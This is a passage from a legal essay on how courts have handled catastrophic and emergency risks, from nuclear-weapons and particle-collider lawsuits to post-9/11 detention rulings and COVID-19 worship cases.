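On November 9 the women asked for a temporary order to stop the deployment. The judge refused, partly because a newspaper article they had submitted put the start of deployment two weeks away. Deployment started five days later, and the women asked again and lost. The judge later suspended the exchange of evidence while he considered whether he could hear the case.

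In July 1984 Judge David Edelstein dismissed *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* as a political question (Edelstein 1984). He applied *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision that lists six signs of such a question, any one of which is enough. He did not find the first, that the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch, because the women were asking whether the deployment was legal, not whether it was wise. He did find the second, a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards". To rule for the women he would have had to find that the missiles increased the risk of war, and he thought courts "simply incapable of determining the effect of the missile deployment on world peace". The White House, the CIA and foreign governments held much of the evidence, and no court could obtain some of it.

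In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in a few paragraphs. They did not fault Edelstein's analysis, but thought it "even clearer" that the Constitution gave the issue to the political branches, a ground he had rejected. They found the claims of the two members of Congress premature.

Edelstein's reasoning has a weakness. The women did have legal standards to rely on, in the law of injuries and constitutional rights, but they lacked proof. Courts usually deal with missing proof by ruling against the party that has to supply it. That leaves the next claimant free to bring better evidence, whereas a political question ruling turns the next claimant away however good the evidence is. Edelstein answered that uncertainty was itself the reason to leave forecasts to elected officials. But he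 made his own forecast in a footnote, writing that an injunction would hand the Soviet Union one of its objectives and leave it no incentive to reduce its arms.

His best argument was that an injunction could seriously weaken NATO's ability to deter the Soviet nuclear threat. If the missiles did deter an attack, a court that removed them might cause the war the women feared. The missiles stayed until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap them, and no war came. This fits the government's view that deployment would bring the Soviets to negotiate, but it does not prove the women wrong, because a reckless decision can still turn out well.

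Edelstein also quoted *Pauling v. McNamara* (1963), in which eight Nobel laureates and more than two hundred other people sued to stop nuclear weapons tests. Warren Burger, later chief justice, wrote in that case that on national defense the people are "in a sense, at the mercy of their elected representatives", whom they can vote out. Most of the Greenham claimants had only part of that remedy, because they could vote in Britain, whose government had agreed to take the missiles, but not in American elections.

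Courts did hear narrower nuclear claims. The Air Force was building a network of radio towers designed to keep working during a nuclear war, and opponents in Oregon wanted it to study the environmental effects of such a war first. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge*, a federal appeals court held in 1988 that the opponents had standing because members lived in or used areas near the towers. The court found no political question because the opponents were not attacking defense policy in general. They still lost, because the court ruled that the Air Force did not have to study the effects of nuclear war. In a case about the MX missile, another appeals court allowed claims about the missile's peacetime effects but refused to consider its use in war.

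These cases fit a wider pattern described in *The Power to (Not) Decide* (Dohrman, 2026), which argues that courts rarely reach the merits of war-powers suits and that this is partly why Congress's efforts to limit presidents' power to use force have failed.

### The International Court of Justice in 1996

In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court took up the question without having to predict a war. Some governments objected that the question was political, but the judges replied that a question can have political aspects and still be a legal one. They gave an advisory opinion, which is not binding, on July 8, 1996.

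The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with the UN Charter's limits on force and with the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians. They found, by eleven votes to three, no complete ban on the weapons in treaties or customary law. The most important paragraph split the fourteen judges seven to seven, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with his casting vote. In the first half of that paragraph, the court said that nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict. In the second half, it said that it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defense, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake".

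Ten of the fourteen judges thought that using nuclear weapons is at least generally illegal, even though the vote on the paragraph was tied. The ten were the seven who voted for it and three who voted against it, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, who found it too permissive because they thought the weapons were always unlawful. Rosalyn Higgins, who also voted against, objected that a court should not answer a legal question by saying that it cannot tell.

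The court left open the case in which a government is most likely to consider using nuclear weapons. A government that expects to be destroyed can argue that the court did not condemn its choice. Its opponent can reply that an undecided question is not permission, and that the rules protecting civilians apply even when a state's survival is at stake. The judges said they left the question open partly because they lacked facts. Governments that defended limited use of smaller weapons had not shown when such use would be lawful, or whether it would stay limited.

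The judges also agreed unanimously that governments must negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament and conclude those talks. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce a similar duty in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *The Republic of the Marshall Islands v. The United States of America*, a federal judge in California dismissed the claim, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017, partly on political question grounds. A year earlier, the International Court of Justice had declined to decide the islands' cases against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found no legal dispute between the parties when the islands sued.

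### Launch on warning and the president's order

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, objected to launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles when sensors and computers report an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), he argued that the policy took away Congress's power to declare war. At the hearing in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer asked the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to declare that even having the capability to launch on warning was unconstitutional.

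False alarms were the strongest part of his case. In June 1980, a worn-out, dime-sized circuit made the American warning system report Soviet missiles that did not exist, and the Pacific command's emergency command plane was in the air seven minutes after it was ordered to take off. The computer scientist Borning (1987) asked whether such a failure could start a war by accident and whether a responsible country would adopt launch on warning.

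The trial judge dismissed Johnson's suit in 1984 as political. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1985 because he had no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy. That ground is narrower, but hard to overcome because governments keep their launch plans secret. Johnson sued again over how the government was carrying out the policy, and the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal in 1988. Neither suit led a court to restrict the policy.

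Johnson had to sue in advance because a court could do nothing after a launch order. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine offshore may take half that. Officers need some of this time to detect and confirm the attack, and crews need some to launch before the warheads arrive. Ronald Reagan, the defendant in the Greenham case, wrote in his 1990 memoir that he would have had six minutes to decide.

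The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. He proves his identity with a code from a card he carries, the Pentagon sends an encrypted message to the crews, and they fire. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, and Robert Kehler, a former head of the US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that they could do so. When a senator asked what would happen next, he replied that he did not know exactly. Military lawyers review the standing plans, so most of the legal scrutiny takes place inside the executive, years before any order.

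The six-minute figure applies to an attack already on its way. A president who meant to use nuclear weapons first might consider it for days. A court would then have time to act, but there would probably be no claimant, because hardly anyone outside the government would know. If people did know, a judge would face Edelstein's question again, perhaps hours before a war. To grant interim relief, the judge would have to order the commander in chief not to use the weapons, based on evidence the judge had just seen.

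Some proposals therefore rely on Congress to check the president. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) reported a dispute among lawyers over a statute that would have given a congressional committee a say in the president's use of nuclear weapons. One lawyer thought it unconstitutional because Congress cannot delegate its power to a committee and the plan interfered with military command. Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House of Representatives, and the law professor William Banks defended it. Later bills would have barred a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war, but Congress has not passed any of them.

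### Orders drafted before the war

Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have also prepared draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, that a president might sign after a nuclear attack. They include proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress, and all are classified. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, have pieced together some of the contents from budget papers, old memos and files in presidential libraries. According to those records, earlier drafts covered censorship, the detention of people the government considered dangerous, and the suspension of habeas corpus. The current drafts may differ. By 2025, no complete document had become public, and no president was publicly known to have signed one.

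A related plan did become public in 2007. In July 1950, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had sent the White House a proposal to suspend habeas corpus and detain about 12,000 people on an FBI list, nearly all of them US citizens. The detainees would have had hearings before a judge and two citizens, without the ordinary rules of evidence. There is no sign that President Truman approved it.

Such a draft is hard to challenge because it injures nobody until a president signs it, and judges might then see it for the first time in the days after an attack. In *Endo*, the Supreme Court could free a loyal citizen from a wartime camp because habeas corpus was still available. If a president had suspended it, a judge would first have to decide, as Chief Justice Taney did in 1861, whether a president may do that without Congress. Lawyers who draft in peacetime can consider limits that frightened officials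 would skip, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have done so.

### The collider case and very small chances

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes beams of subatomic particles together. In March 2008, before it started up, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They alleged that the collisions might create a small black hole, or a kind of matter that would convert the rest of the planet into more of itself. A safety report by CERN, the European body that runs the machine, found "no basis for any concerns".

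In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider because the federal government was not involved enough in the project. The plaintiffs had relied on an environmental statute that applies only to a "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, about 9 percent, and had no vote in running it. Gillmor did not decide who was right about the physics or whether the plaintiffs had standing.

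The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) is a three-page memorandum that sets no precedent. The judges affirmed the lower court's decision on a different ground, that Wagner lacked standing. A claimant must show "some credible threat of harm", and Wagner had shown at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". The judges added that even if he had shown a threat, a ruling against the US government would change nothing because it did not control the collider.

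Neither court put a number on the risk. The figure people often quote comes from a 1999 paper by three physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, about an earlier collider in New York State. From evidence about collisions in nature, they calculated that the chance of a disaster was below 1 in 50 million. Applied to a world of 8 billion people, the figure gives:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 160 expected deaths

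The physicist Adrian Kent made this calculation in 2004 with a smaller population and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that a bound of this size was not reassuring by itself. The bound is an upper limit, however, and the true risk may be zero. Even at that limit, the case against the collider is not overwhelming. If a life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use, 160 expected deaths come to $1.6 billion, a little over a quarter of the collider's cost. This total does not count the future people who would never be born.

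Courts have accepted small risks as grounds to sue when many people face them separately. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Even by the estimate of the industry side, which had joined the case to defend the rule, each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from it was about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two or three cases, and the chance that at least one member would fall ill was about 92 percent. A collider disaster would kill everyone or no one, so the chance that at least one member of a group would die is at most 1 in 50 million, whatever the group's size. A judge who asks whether someone in the group will probably be harmed would hear the pesticide case and dismiss the collider case, even though the collider's expected death toll at that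 maximum risk is 160.

The government also argued, according to Ashley Tan, an editor of a University of Michigan law journal, that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because the collider could hurt him only by destroying the whole world. The appeals court did not adopt this argument, which would have had the kind of result the Supreme Court warned against in 1973. The Supreme Court said then that refusing to hear people because many others are also injured would put the most widespread harms beyond challenge.

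Eric Johnson, a law professor, proposed another approach in *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 article in the *Tennessee Law Review*. He accepted that judges cannot settle disputes in particle physics, but argued that they could examine how far to trust the scientists who said the collider was safe. Judges could ask whether the underlying theory was well established, how likely a mistake in the calculations was, whether the scientists had looked hard for evidence of danger, and what they stood to lose. Johnson noted that the reasons for confidence had changed. Physicists first thought the collider could not make black holes. When newer theories suggested that it might, they argued that the black holes would evaporate. By 2008 CERN also relied on the survival of dense stars that cosmic rays had been striking for billions of years.

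Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a mathematical version of the point in *Probing the Improbable*, which they published in the same period. A safety argument can be wrong, so the chance of disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a judge might learn more from how often such reports are wrong than from what this one concluded.

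Critics reply that anyone can invent a catastrophe. *But the World Might Explode*, from the Atlantic Legal Foundation, which took part in the case, objected that Wagner's theory contradicted all credible scientific evidence and that similar warnings about the New York collider had preceded ten safe years. Those ten years are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would have been left to record a catastrophe. The rest of the objection is harder to answer. If a tiny probability multiplied by the world's population is enough to stop a project, a claimant can stop any project by naming a large enough disaster, and the other side can invent a disaster that stopping it would cause.

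Johnson's method deals with part of this problem by requiring a claimant to show something wrong with the safety review, not just describe a catastrophe. But the method does not specify how unreliable the review must be before a court should act, and most people qualified to check collider physics work in that field. A less disruptive remedy would be to order an outside review and let the project continue. The Hawaii court could not have effectively ordered even that, because CERN controlled the machine and the claimants had never properly served it with the suit.

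## Detention without trial in Britain after 11 September 2001

In the nuclear cases, judges declined to weigh forecasts of war. In December 2004 Britain's highest court, then a committee of the House of Lords, accepted the government's forecast of terrorist attacks but still ruled against the detention measure based on it.

Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of domestic security, imprison foreigners indefinitely without charge or trial if he reasonably believed that they endangered national security and suspected them of links to international terrorism. The House of Commons had three days to debate the bill's 125 clauses. On December 19, 2001, officials detained the first eight men, most of them in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. They used the power against sixteen people in all.

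### What Article 15 allows

The government wanted to deport these men but could not. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, had ruled that a government may not send anyone to a country where he faces a real risk of torture, however dangerous he is. Article 5 of the Convention lets a government detain foreigners while it is arranging to deport them, but not once deportation is impossible. Ministers also said they could not always prosecute, because criminal courts excluded some of the evidence and required a high standard of proof.

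Article 15 lets a government derogate from Article 5 "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must be consistent with the country's other duties under international law. The government must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organization behind the Convention, what it has done and why, and report when the measures end. It can never derogate from the ban on torture.

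On December 18, 2001, the day before the first detentions, Britain notified the Council of Europe that it was derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights. The notice, which the European Court of Human Rights reproduced in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), covered only the right to liberty in Article 5, and not Article 14, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. None of the Council's other 44 members had found it necessary to derogate from Article 5.

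The detainees could bring a challenge before the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal Parliament had created after *Chahal*. In July 2002 SIAC found that the emergency was real but that the detention power discriminated against foreigners. The Court of Appeal reversed the finding of discrimination in October, and the detainees appealed to the Lords.

### Was the life of the nation under threat?

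Nine judges in the House of Lords, instead of the usual five, heard *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). The detainees argued that an emergency must be imminent and temporary, and that this one was neither. A minister had said in October 2001 that there was no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to Britain, and officials would not say when the danger might end. A parliamentary committee had complained that the Home Secretary showed it no evidence of an emergency. The Attorney General answered that al-Qaeda could strike at any time without warning, and that a government need not wait for a disaster before trying to prevent it.

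Eight of the nine judges let the government's assessment stand. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, had misgivings but accepted it for three reasons. SIAC, which had seen the secret evidence, had made no legal error. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961) the Strasbourg court had accepted that fairly low-level violence by the Irish Republican Army threatened the life of the Irish nation, and Britain after September 11 was in much more danger. Finally, judging whether terrorists would strike meant predicting human behavior, and Bingham thought elected politicians should do that. Lord Scott had "very great doubt" that the threat was grave enough and recalled the faulty intelligence that preceded the invasion of Iraq, but he gave the Home Secretary the benefit of the doubt.

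Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He accepted that credible plots existed and that Britain could well suffer attacks like those in New York and Madrid, but he denied that such attacks would threaten the life of the nation, which he took to mean the survival of its institutions and values. Nazi Germany had threatened that, he wrote, but "there is no doubt that we shall survive Al-Qaeda". He thought the real threat to the life of the nation came from laws such as the 2001 Act.

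Three years earlier, in a deportation case called *Rehman*, Hoffmann had urged judges to respect ministers' decisions on national security. His two opinions are consistent if we separate fact from law. In 2004 he accepted the government's account of what terrorists might do, but decided for himself what Article 15 meant. Bingham treated the whole question as mainly political, including how bad an attack has to be to count. Hoffmann seems to be right about who decides, since interpreting a legal condition is ordinary work for a judge, though his definition is open to dispute.

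### Why the detention power failed

The Attorney General argued that the response to the emergency was also a political choice. Bingham rejected this, partly because Parliament had expressly given courts the job of reviewing the derogation. Seven judges, including Bingham, found that the detention power went further than the emergency strictly required.

The judges relied largely on the government's own evidence and statements. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) had found that British citizens were part of the threat. Officials estimated that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan in five years, and official reviewers learned that nearly half of those suspected of international terrorism were British. Yet ministers had not sought a power to detain citizens, and wrote in 2004 that such "draconian" powers would be difficult to justify.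 Lord Rodger deferred to that judgment and reasoned that if ministers could contain British suspects without detaining them, they had no strict need to detain foreigners who posed a comparable threat.

The detainees could also leave prison whenever another country would take them. One went to Morocco three days after his detention began. Another went to France, where the authorities released him almost immediately. SIAC had taken this freedom as a sign that the government had tailored the measure narrowly, but Bingham could not see why a dangerous terrorist would stop being dangerous in France. He also thought milder measures would work. SIAC had bailed one detainee on condition that he stay at home, wear an electronic tag, telephone a security company five times a day and see only approved visitors.

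The finding of discrimination rested on the same facts. The Attorney General compared the detainees with foreigners whom Britain could deport, but the majority compared them with British suspects, whom Britain could not deport either. Since the government had not derogated from Article 14, the emergency did not excuse treating the foreigners worse.

A government can end the unequal treatment by detaining citizens too, and SIAC had seen "powerful arguments" for a power that covered British suspects. Hoffmann gave no view on discrimination because he did not want to suggest that extending the power to citizens would make it acceptable. The majority's finding that the detention was not strictly necessary is a better safeguard, but Rodger's reasoning for it depends on ministers continuing to say that they do not need to detain citizens.

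The detainees won by eight votes to one, with only Lord Walker voting to dismiss their appeals. He thought that a government facing enemies who rely on secrecy and surprise must be free to take precautions. He also thought that detaining British citizens, who have a right to live in Britain, would be a graver intrusion than holding foreigners in "a prison with three walls", which they could leave by going abroad. He noted that SIAC reviewed each case regularly and that the power would expire unless Parliament renewed it. By his count, the Home Secretary had certified only seventeen people in nearly three years, which was far more selective than General DeWitt's removal of everyone of Japanese descent from the American West Coast. But Walker gave a better explanation of why ministers spared British suspects than of why they had to detain the foreigners.

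Bingham also quoted the 1984 opinion in which Judge Patel cleared Fred Korematsu and warned that claims of military necessity must not shield a government from scrutiny. This partly supports Cole's view that rulings written after one crisis restrain governments in the next, although an American trial judge's warning could not bind the Lords. Walker noted that Parliament left internment out of its terrorism law in 2000 because it had gone badly during the world wars and in Northern Ireland, a restraint that came from experience rather than from any ruling.

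### Why nobody went free

The judges quashed the order behind the derogation and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, such a declaration leaves the statute in force until Parliament changes it. Lord Scott wrote that the declaration's effect on the lawfulness of the detention was "nil". Baroness Hale explained that the detainees had challenged the law itself, not the individual decisions to hold them, so the judges had no power in the case to order their release.

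The government held the detainees for almost three more months. The detention power was due to lapse in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it, and ministers replaced it with control orders. These let the Home Secretary restrict where a suspect lived, when he went out, whom he met and whether he could use a telephone or the internet. They applied to British citizens as well as foreigners, which ended the discrimination. The remaining detainees left prison that month and went straight onto control orders. In 2007 the Lords ruled that orders confining suspects to small flats for eighteen hours a day deprived them of their liberty.

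Britain's remedy depended on ministers and Parliament choosing to act, which they did within three months. This weakness may have made the ruling easier to give, since the judges did not have to fear that it would immediately release someone who would then carry out an attack.

### Secret evidence

SIAC could examine intelligence that the detainee and his lawyers never saw. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, saw this closed material, cross-examined officials about it and argued on the detainee's behalf, but could not discuss it with him. If the closed material placed the detainee at a meeting on a certain day, the advocate could not ask him where he had been. SIAC decided only whether the Home Secretary's suspicion that he was a terrorist was reasonable, not whether he was one. By December 2004 it had cancelled one of sixteen certificates.

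The Lords did not decide whether this procedure was fair. The European Court of Human Rights did so in February 2009, when it also agreed with the Lords that the detention had been disproportionate and discriminatory. It accepted that a government may withhold evidence for security reasons, but held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. Five of the men lost on this point because they had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects on given dates. Four others won. The government had shown one of them records of large sums passing through his bank account, but had kept secret the evidence connecting the money to terrorism.

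The court awarded nine men between €1,700 and €3,900 each. ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) noted that the awards were lower than usual because the judges accepted that there had been an emergency and that the government had acted in good faith.

In June 2009 the House of Lords applied the same minimum of disclosure to control orders. Hoffmann agreed only because he thought Britain was bound by the Strasbourg ruling, which he considered wrong. He had been the judge hardest on the government over the emergency, but he was among the most willing to let it keep its evidence secret. The government revoked some control orders rather than disclose more.

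### Did the London bombings answer Lord Hoffmann?

On July 7, 2005, less than seven months after the Lords ruled, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's underground trains and a bus. Two weeks later another group's bombs failed to explode properly. In 2009 the Strasbourg judges cited these attacks as proof that the danger had been real. They also rejected Hoffmann's definition, noting that their earlier decisions had not required a threat to the institutions of the state.

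The London bombings of July 2005 count strongly against the detainees' argument that no attack was imminent. They do not refute Lord Hoffmann, who had expected attacks but said that Britain would survive them, and Parliament and the courts did go on working. The bombings also support the majority's criticism of the detention power, because three of the four bombers were British-born and the 2001 Act allowed the detention only of foreign nationals.

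Hoffmann's view would be harder to defend after a much larger attack. The government's evidence included signs that terrorists were preparing to use weapons of mass destruction, which his opinion does not discuss. On his definition, an attack that killed a hundred thousand people but left the country's institutions standing might not justify derogation. He could reply that governments always have a duty to save lives and have strong ordinary powers to do so. That reply is persuasive about detaining sixteen men, but less so about measures a government might need after a biological attack.

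### Guantánamo and the time it took

The first prisoners reached the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, on January 11, 2002, about three weeks after the first detentions in Britain. The Bush administration argued that US courts could not hear habeas petitions from foreigners held there. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they could. On the same day it decided *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, about a US citizen whom American forces had taken into custody in Afghanistan and later held in military jails in the United States. The main opinion accepted that Congress had authorized his detention, but required the government to tell him the factual basis for it and give him a fair chance to answer before a neutral decision-maker. The Strasbourg judges set a similar minimum five years later. The US government sent Hamdi to Saudi Arabia without holding a hearing.

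Congress responded to *Rasul* with statutes in 2005 and 2006 that barred courts from hearing habeas corpus petitions from Guantánamo detainees. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Court held, five to four, that the bar was an unconstitutional suspension of habeas corpus.

| Ruling | Detention began | Date of ruling | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAC | December 2001 | July 30, 2002 | 7 | Found discrimination; reversed on appeal |
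| *Rasul* | January 2002 | June 28, 2004 | 29 | Allowed habeas petitions from Guantánamo |
| *Hamdi* | Late 2001 | June 28, 2004 | About 30 | Required a fair hearing for a citizen |
| *A and others* (Lords) | December 2001 | December 16, 2004 | 36 | Declared the detention power incompatible |
| *Boumediene* | January 2002 | June 12, 2008 | 77 | Struck down the exclusion of review |
| *A. and Others* (Strasbourg) | December 2001 | February 19, 2009 | 86 | Awarded compensation |

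*Rasul*, decided about five and a half months before the Lords' ruling, settled only that a court could hear the prisoners' claims, while the Lords decided whether the detention was justified. British judges could reach that question sooner because Parliament had provided for the challenge in the same act that created the detention power. In the United States, the government contested the courts' jurisdiction and Congress then tried to remove it.

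The highest courts in Britain and the United States ruled while their governments still considered the danger serious. In October 2003 the head of Britain's Security Service saw no prospect of a significant reduction in the threat for at least five years. In this respect the judges did better than the US Supreme Court had in the Hawaii martial-law cases, which it decided after the war. The prisoners still waited years. Lakhdar Boumediene, whom American forces had taken from Bosnia, left Guantánamo for France in May 2009, more than seven years after he arrived and eleven months after he won his case.

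## Pandemic restrictions, 2020–2022

Most pandemic measures lasted only weeks or months, whereas the men Britain and the United States detained after September 11 waited years for rulings. Governors and ministers changed their rules on gatherings, shops and travel so often that a lawsuit could reach the judges after new rules had replaced the ones it challenged. COVID-19 also allows an unusual comparison, because courts in many countries reviewed similar measures to control the same disease, some in the pandemic's first months and some in its second year.

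### *Jacobson* and its two readings

American judges had one leading precedent on epidemics, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered all inhabitants to get a free vaccination unless they had been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and a court fined him five dollars. The trial judge excluded all the evidence he offered in his defense as immaterial. The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, holding that the legislature, not the courts, should decide in the first instance whether vaccination was the best protection against smallpox.

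Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for the majority that courts should strike down a health measure if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or if it violated constitutional rights beyond question. Courts could also intervene if officials used their power in an arbitrary and oppressive way. Harlan was unwilling to read the Massachusetts law as requiring vaccination for an adult whom the vaccine would seriously injure.

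In April 2020 a federal appeals court in New Orleans treated Harlan's test as a special standard for emergencies. Texas had postponed most abortions, saying it needed to save hospital beds and protective equipment. The court held that in an epidemic a state may curtail constitutional rights as long as its measure has some real relation to the crisis and is not a plain invasion of those rights. On this reading, the stricter tests that normally protect speech, worship and other rights do not apply during an epidemic.

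Justice Neil Gorsuch rejected that reading in November 2020. He argued that Harlan had applied roughly the lenient test that courts still use for claims that involve no fundamental right, so *Jacobson* was an ordinary case that arose in an epidemic. He added that Jacobson could have paid the fine or shown that he qualified for an exemption, so the law burdened him much less than closing a church burdens its members.

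Later rulings give Gorsuch some support. In 1922 the Court relied on *Jacobson* to uphold compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren in San Antonio, although the girl who sued alleged that there was no epidemic. The justices evidently did not think the case was only about emergencies. But two months after *Jacobson*, the same Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' working hours, which the state had defended as a health measure. The smallpox outbreak probably made the justices more willing to trust the legislature.

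The *Jacobson* test can offer little protection. In 1927 Justice Holmes cited the case to uphold the forced sterilization of people in Virginia's state institutions. Law professors Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck warned in *Coronavirus, Civil Liberties, and the Courts* (2020) against using *Jacobson* to suspend ordinary review. They argued that a suspension makes sense only for a short crisis with a clear end, and that ordinary tests already leave governments room to act.

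### Churches at the Supreme Court

The first important test came from a Pentecostal church near San Diego, after California limited worship services to 25 percent of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. The church filed on a Tuesday, hoping to hold services on Pentecost Sunday, according to Amy Howe, a journalist who covers the Supreme Court. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), the Court voted five to four that Friday, May 29, not to block the limit.

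Chief Justice Roberts, who cast the deciding vote, was the only member of the majority to give reasons. He compared churches with lectures, concerts, films and sports events, where large groups sit close together for a long time, and found that California restricted those at least as much. Grocery stores and banks were different because people did not gather in large groups or stay long in them. He stressed that there was no cure, effective treatment or vaccine, and that people without symptoms could spread the virus. He wrote that officials acting under such uncertainty needed especially broad latitude, and that judges lacked the expertise to second-guess them. He cited *Jacobson* for the principle that the Constitution entrusts public health mainly to elected officials.

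The church was also asking for an injunction that the lower courts had refused, so it had to show that its rights were "indisputably clear". A vote against it on that standard did not decide whether the cap was lawful. Lower courts nonetheless took Roberts's opinion as guidance, and *The Essential Free Exercise Clause* (Blackman 2021) treats the "South Bay standard" as a distinct phase of the worship litigation.

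Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, compared the church with factories, offices, restaurants and hair salons, which had no 25 percent cap and whose distancing rules the church was willing to follow. His disagreement with Roberts was partly about how the virus spread. Roberts had the better comparison if the main risk came from long indoor gatherings, while Kavanaugh did if distancing and hygiene mattered more than the kind of gathering. In May 2020 nobody knew with much confidence which was true. In July the Court refused, again by five to four, to lift a 50-person cap on worship in Nevada.

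New York's rules were harsher. Governor Andrew Cuomo's order of October 6 (the date is from Gibson Dunn (2020), the Diocese of Brooklyn's law firm) marked areas with rising infections as red or orange zones. It limited religious services to 10 people in red zones and 25 in orange zones, regardless of the building's size. The diocese and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organization, sued. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 on November 25, thirteen days after the diocese applied.

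In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court majority applied strict scrutiny because the order named houses of worship and treated them worse than many businesses. It accepted that stopping the virus was a compelling aim but found the attendance caps stricter than necessary. There had been no outbreak in the diocese's churches since they reopened, and almost all of the 26 affected churches could seat at least 500 people. A health official had testified that a large Brooklyn store could have hundreds of shoppers in a day, while a nearby church could admit only 10 or 25 people to a service. The justices acknowledged that they were not public health experts but said they had a duty to examine seriously the need for "such a drastic measure". They did not mention *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*.

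Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that justices were playing "a deadly game" by second-guessing health officials. She argued that worship services combine large groups, closeness, speaking, singing and long stays indoors, while bicycle repair shops do not. New York had closed theaters and concert halls completely, so she thought the state was treating churches better than comparable places. The trial judge had heard witnesses and found that the state had based its rules on science.

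Sotomayor had the stronger argument about risk. The churches had avoided outbreaks for months while operating at a quarter or a third of capacity, but that did not establish whether larger services would be safe. She is less convincing on the flat caps, because she gives no scientific reason for allowing the same ten people in a chapel and in a 1,000-seat church. Roberts also thought the caps seemed unduly restrictive. The majority could make this criticism without epidemiological evidence, by comparing the limit with the size of the room.

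Roberts nonetheless dissented, because Cuomo had moved the claimants' areas into a milder yellow zone while the application was pending. The majority answered that the governor could move them back without notice. He had changed zone boundaries on eight dates in under five weeks, and another reclassification late in the week might keep people from worship before a court could act. The injunction had no immediate effect on the claimants, but it barred Cuomo from reimposing the caps on them.

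*Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* had more effect outside New York. Within weeks the justices told lower courts to reconsider cases from California, Colorado and New Jersey in light of it. In February 2021 South Bay United Pentecostal Church returned to the Supreme Court to challenge a complete ban on indoor worship in most of California. In the second *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the Court lifted that ban but left a 25 percent capacity limit and a ban on singing in force. Chief Justice Roberts repeated that judges owe health officials significant deference, but he voted against the total ban because he did not think a limit of zero, even in the largest cathedral, reflected any expert judgment.

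### Two federal measures that lacked a statute

The Supreme Court next blocked measures from federal agencies, without disputing the danger of the pandemic. In March 2020, Congress banned evictions from federally supported housing for 120 days. After that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own in September, covering all rental housing in the country, on the theory that evicted tenants would move and spread the virus. Congress extended the CDC's ban by a month, and the CDC then extended it three more times.

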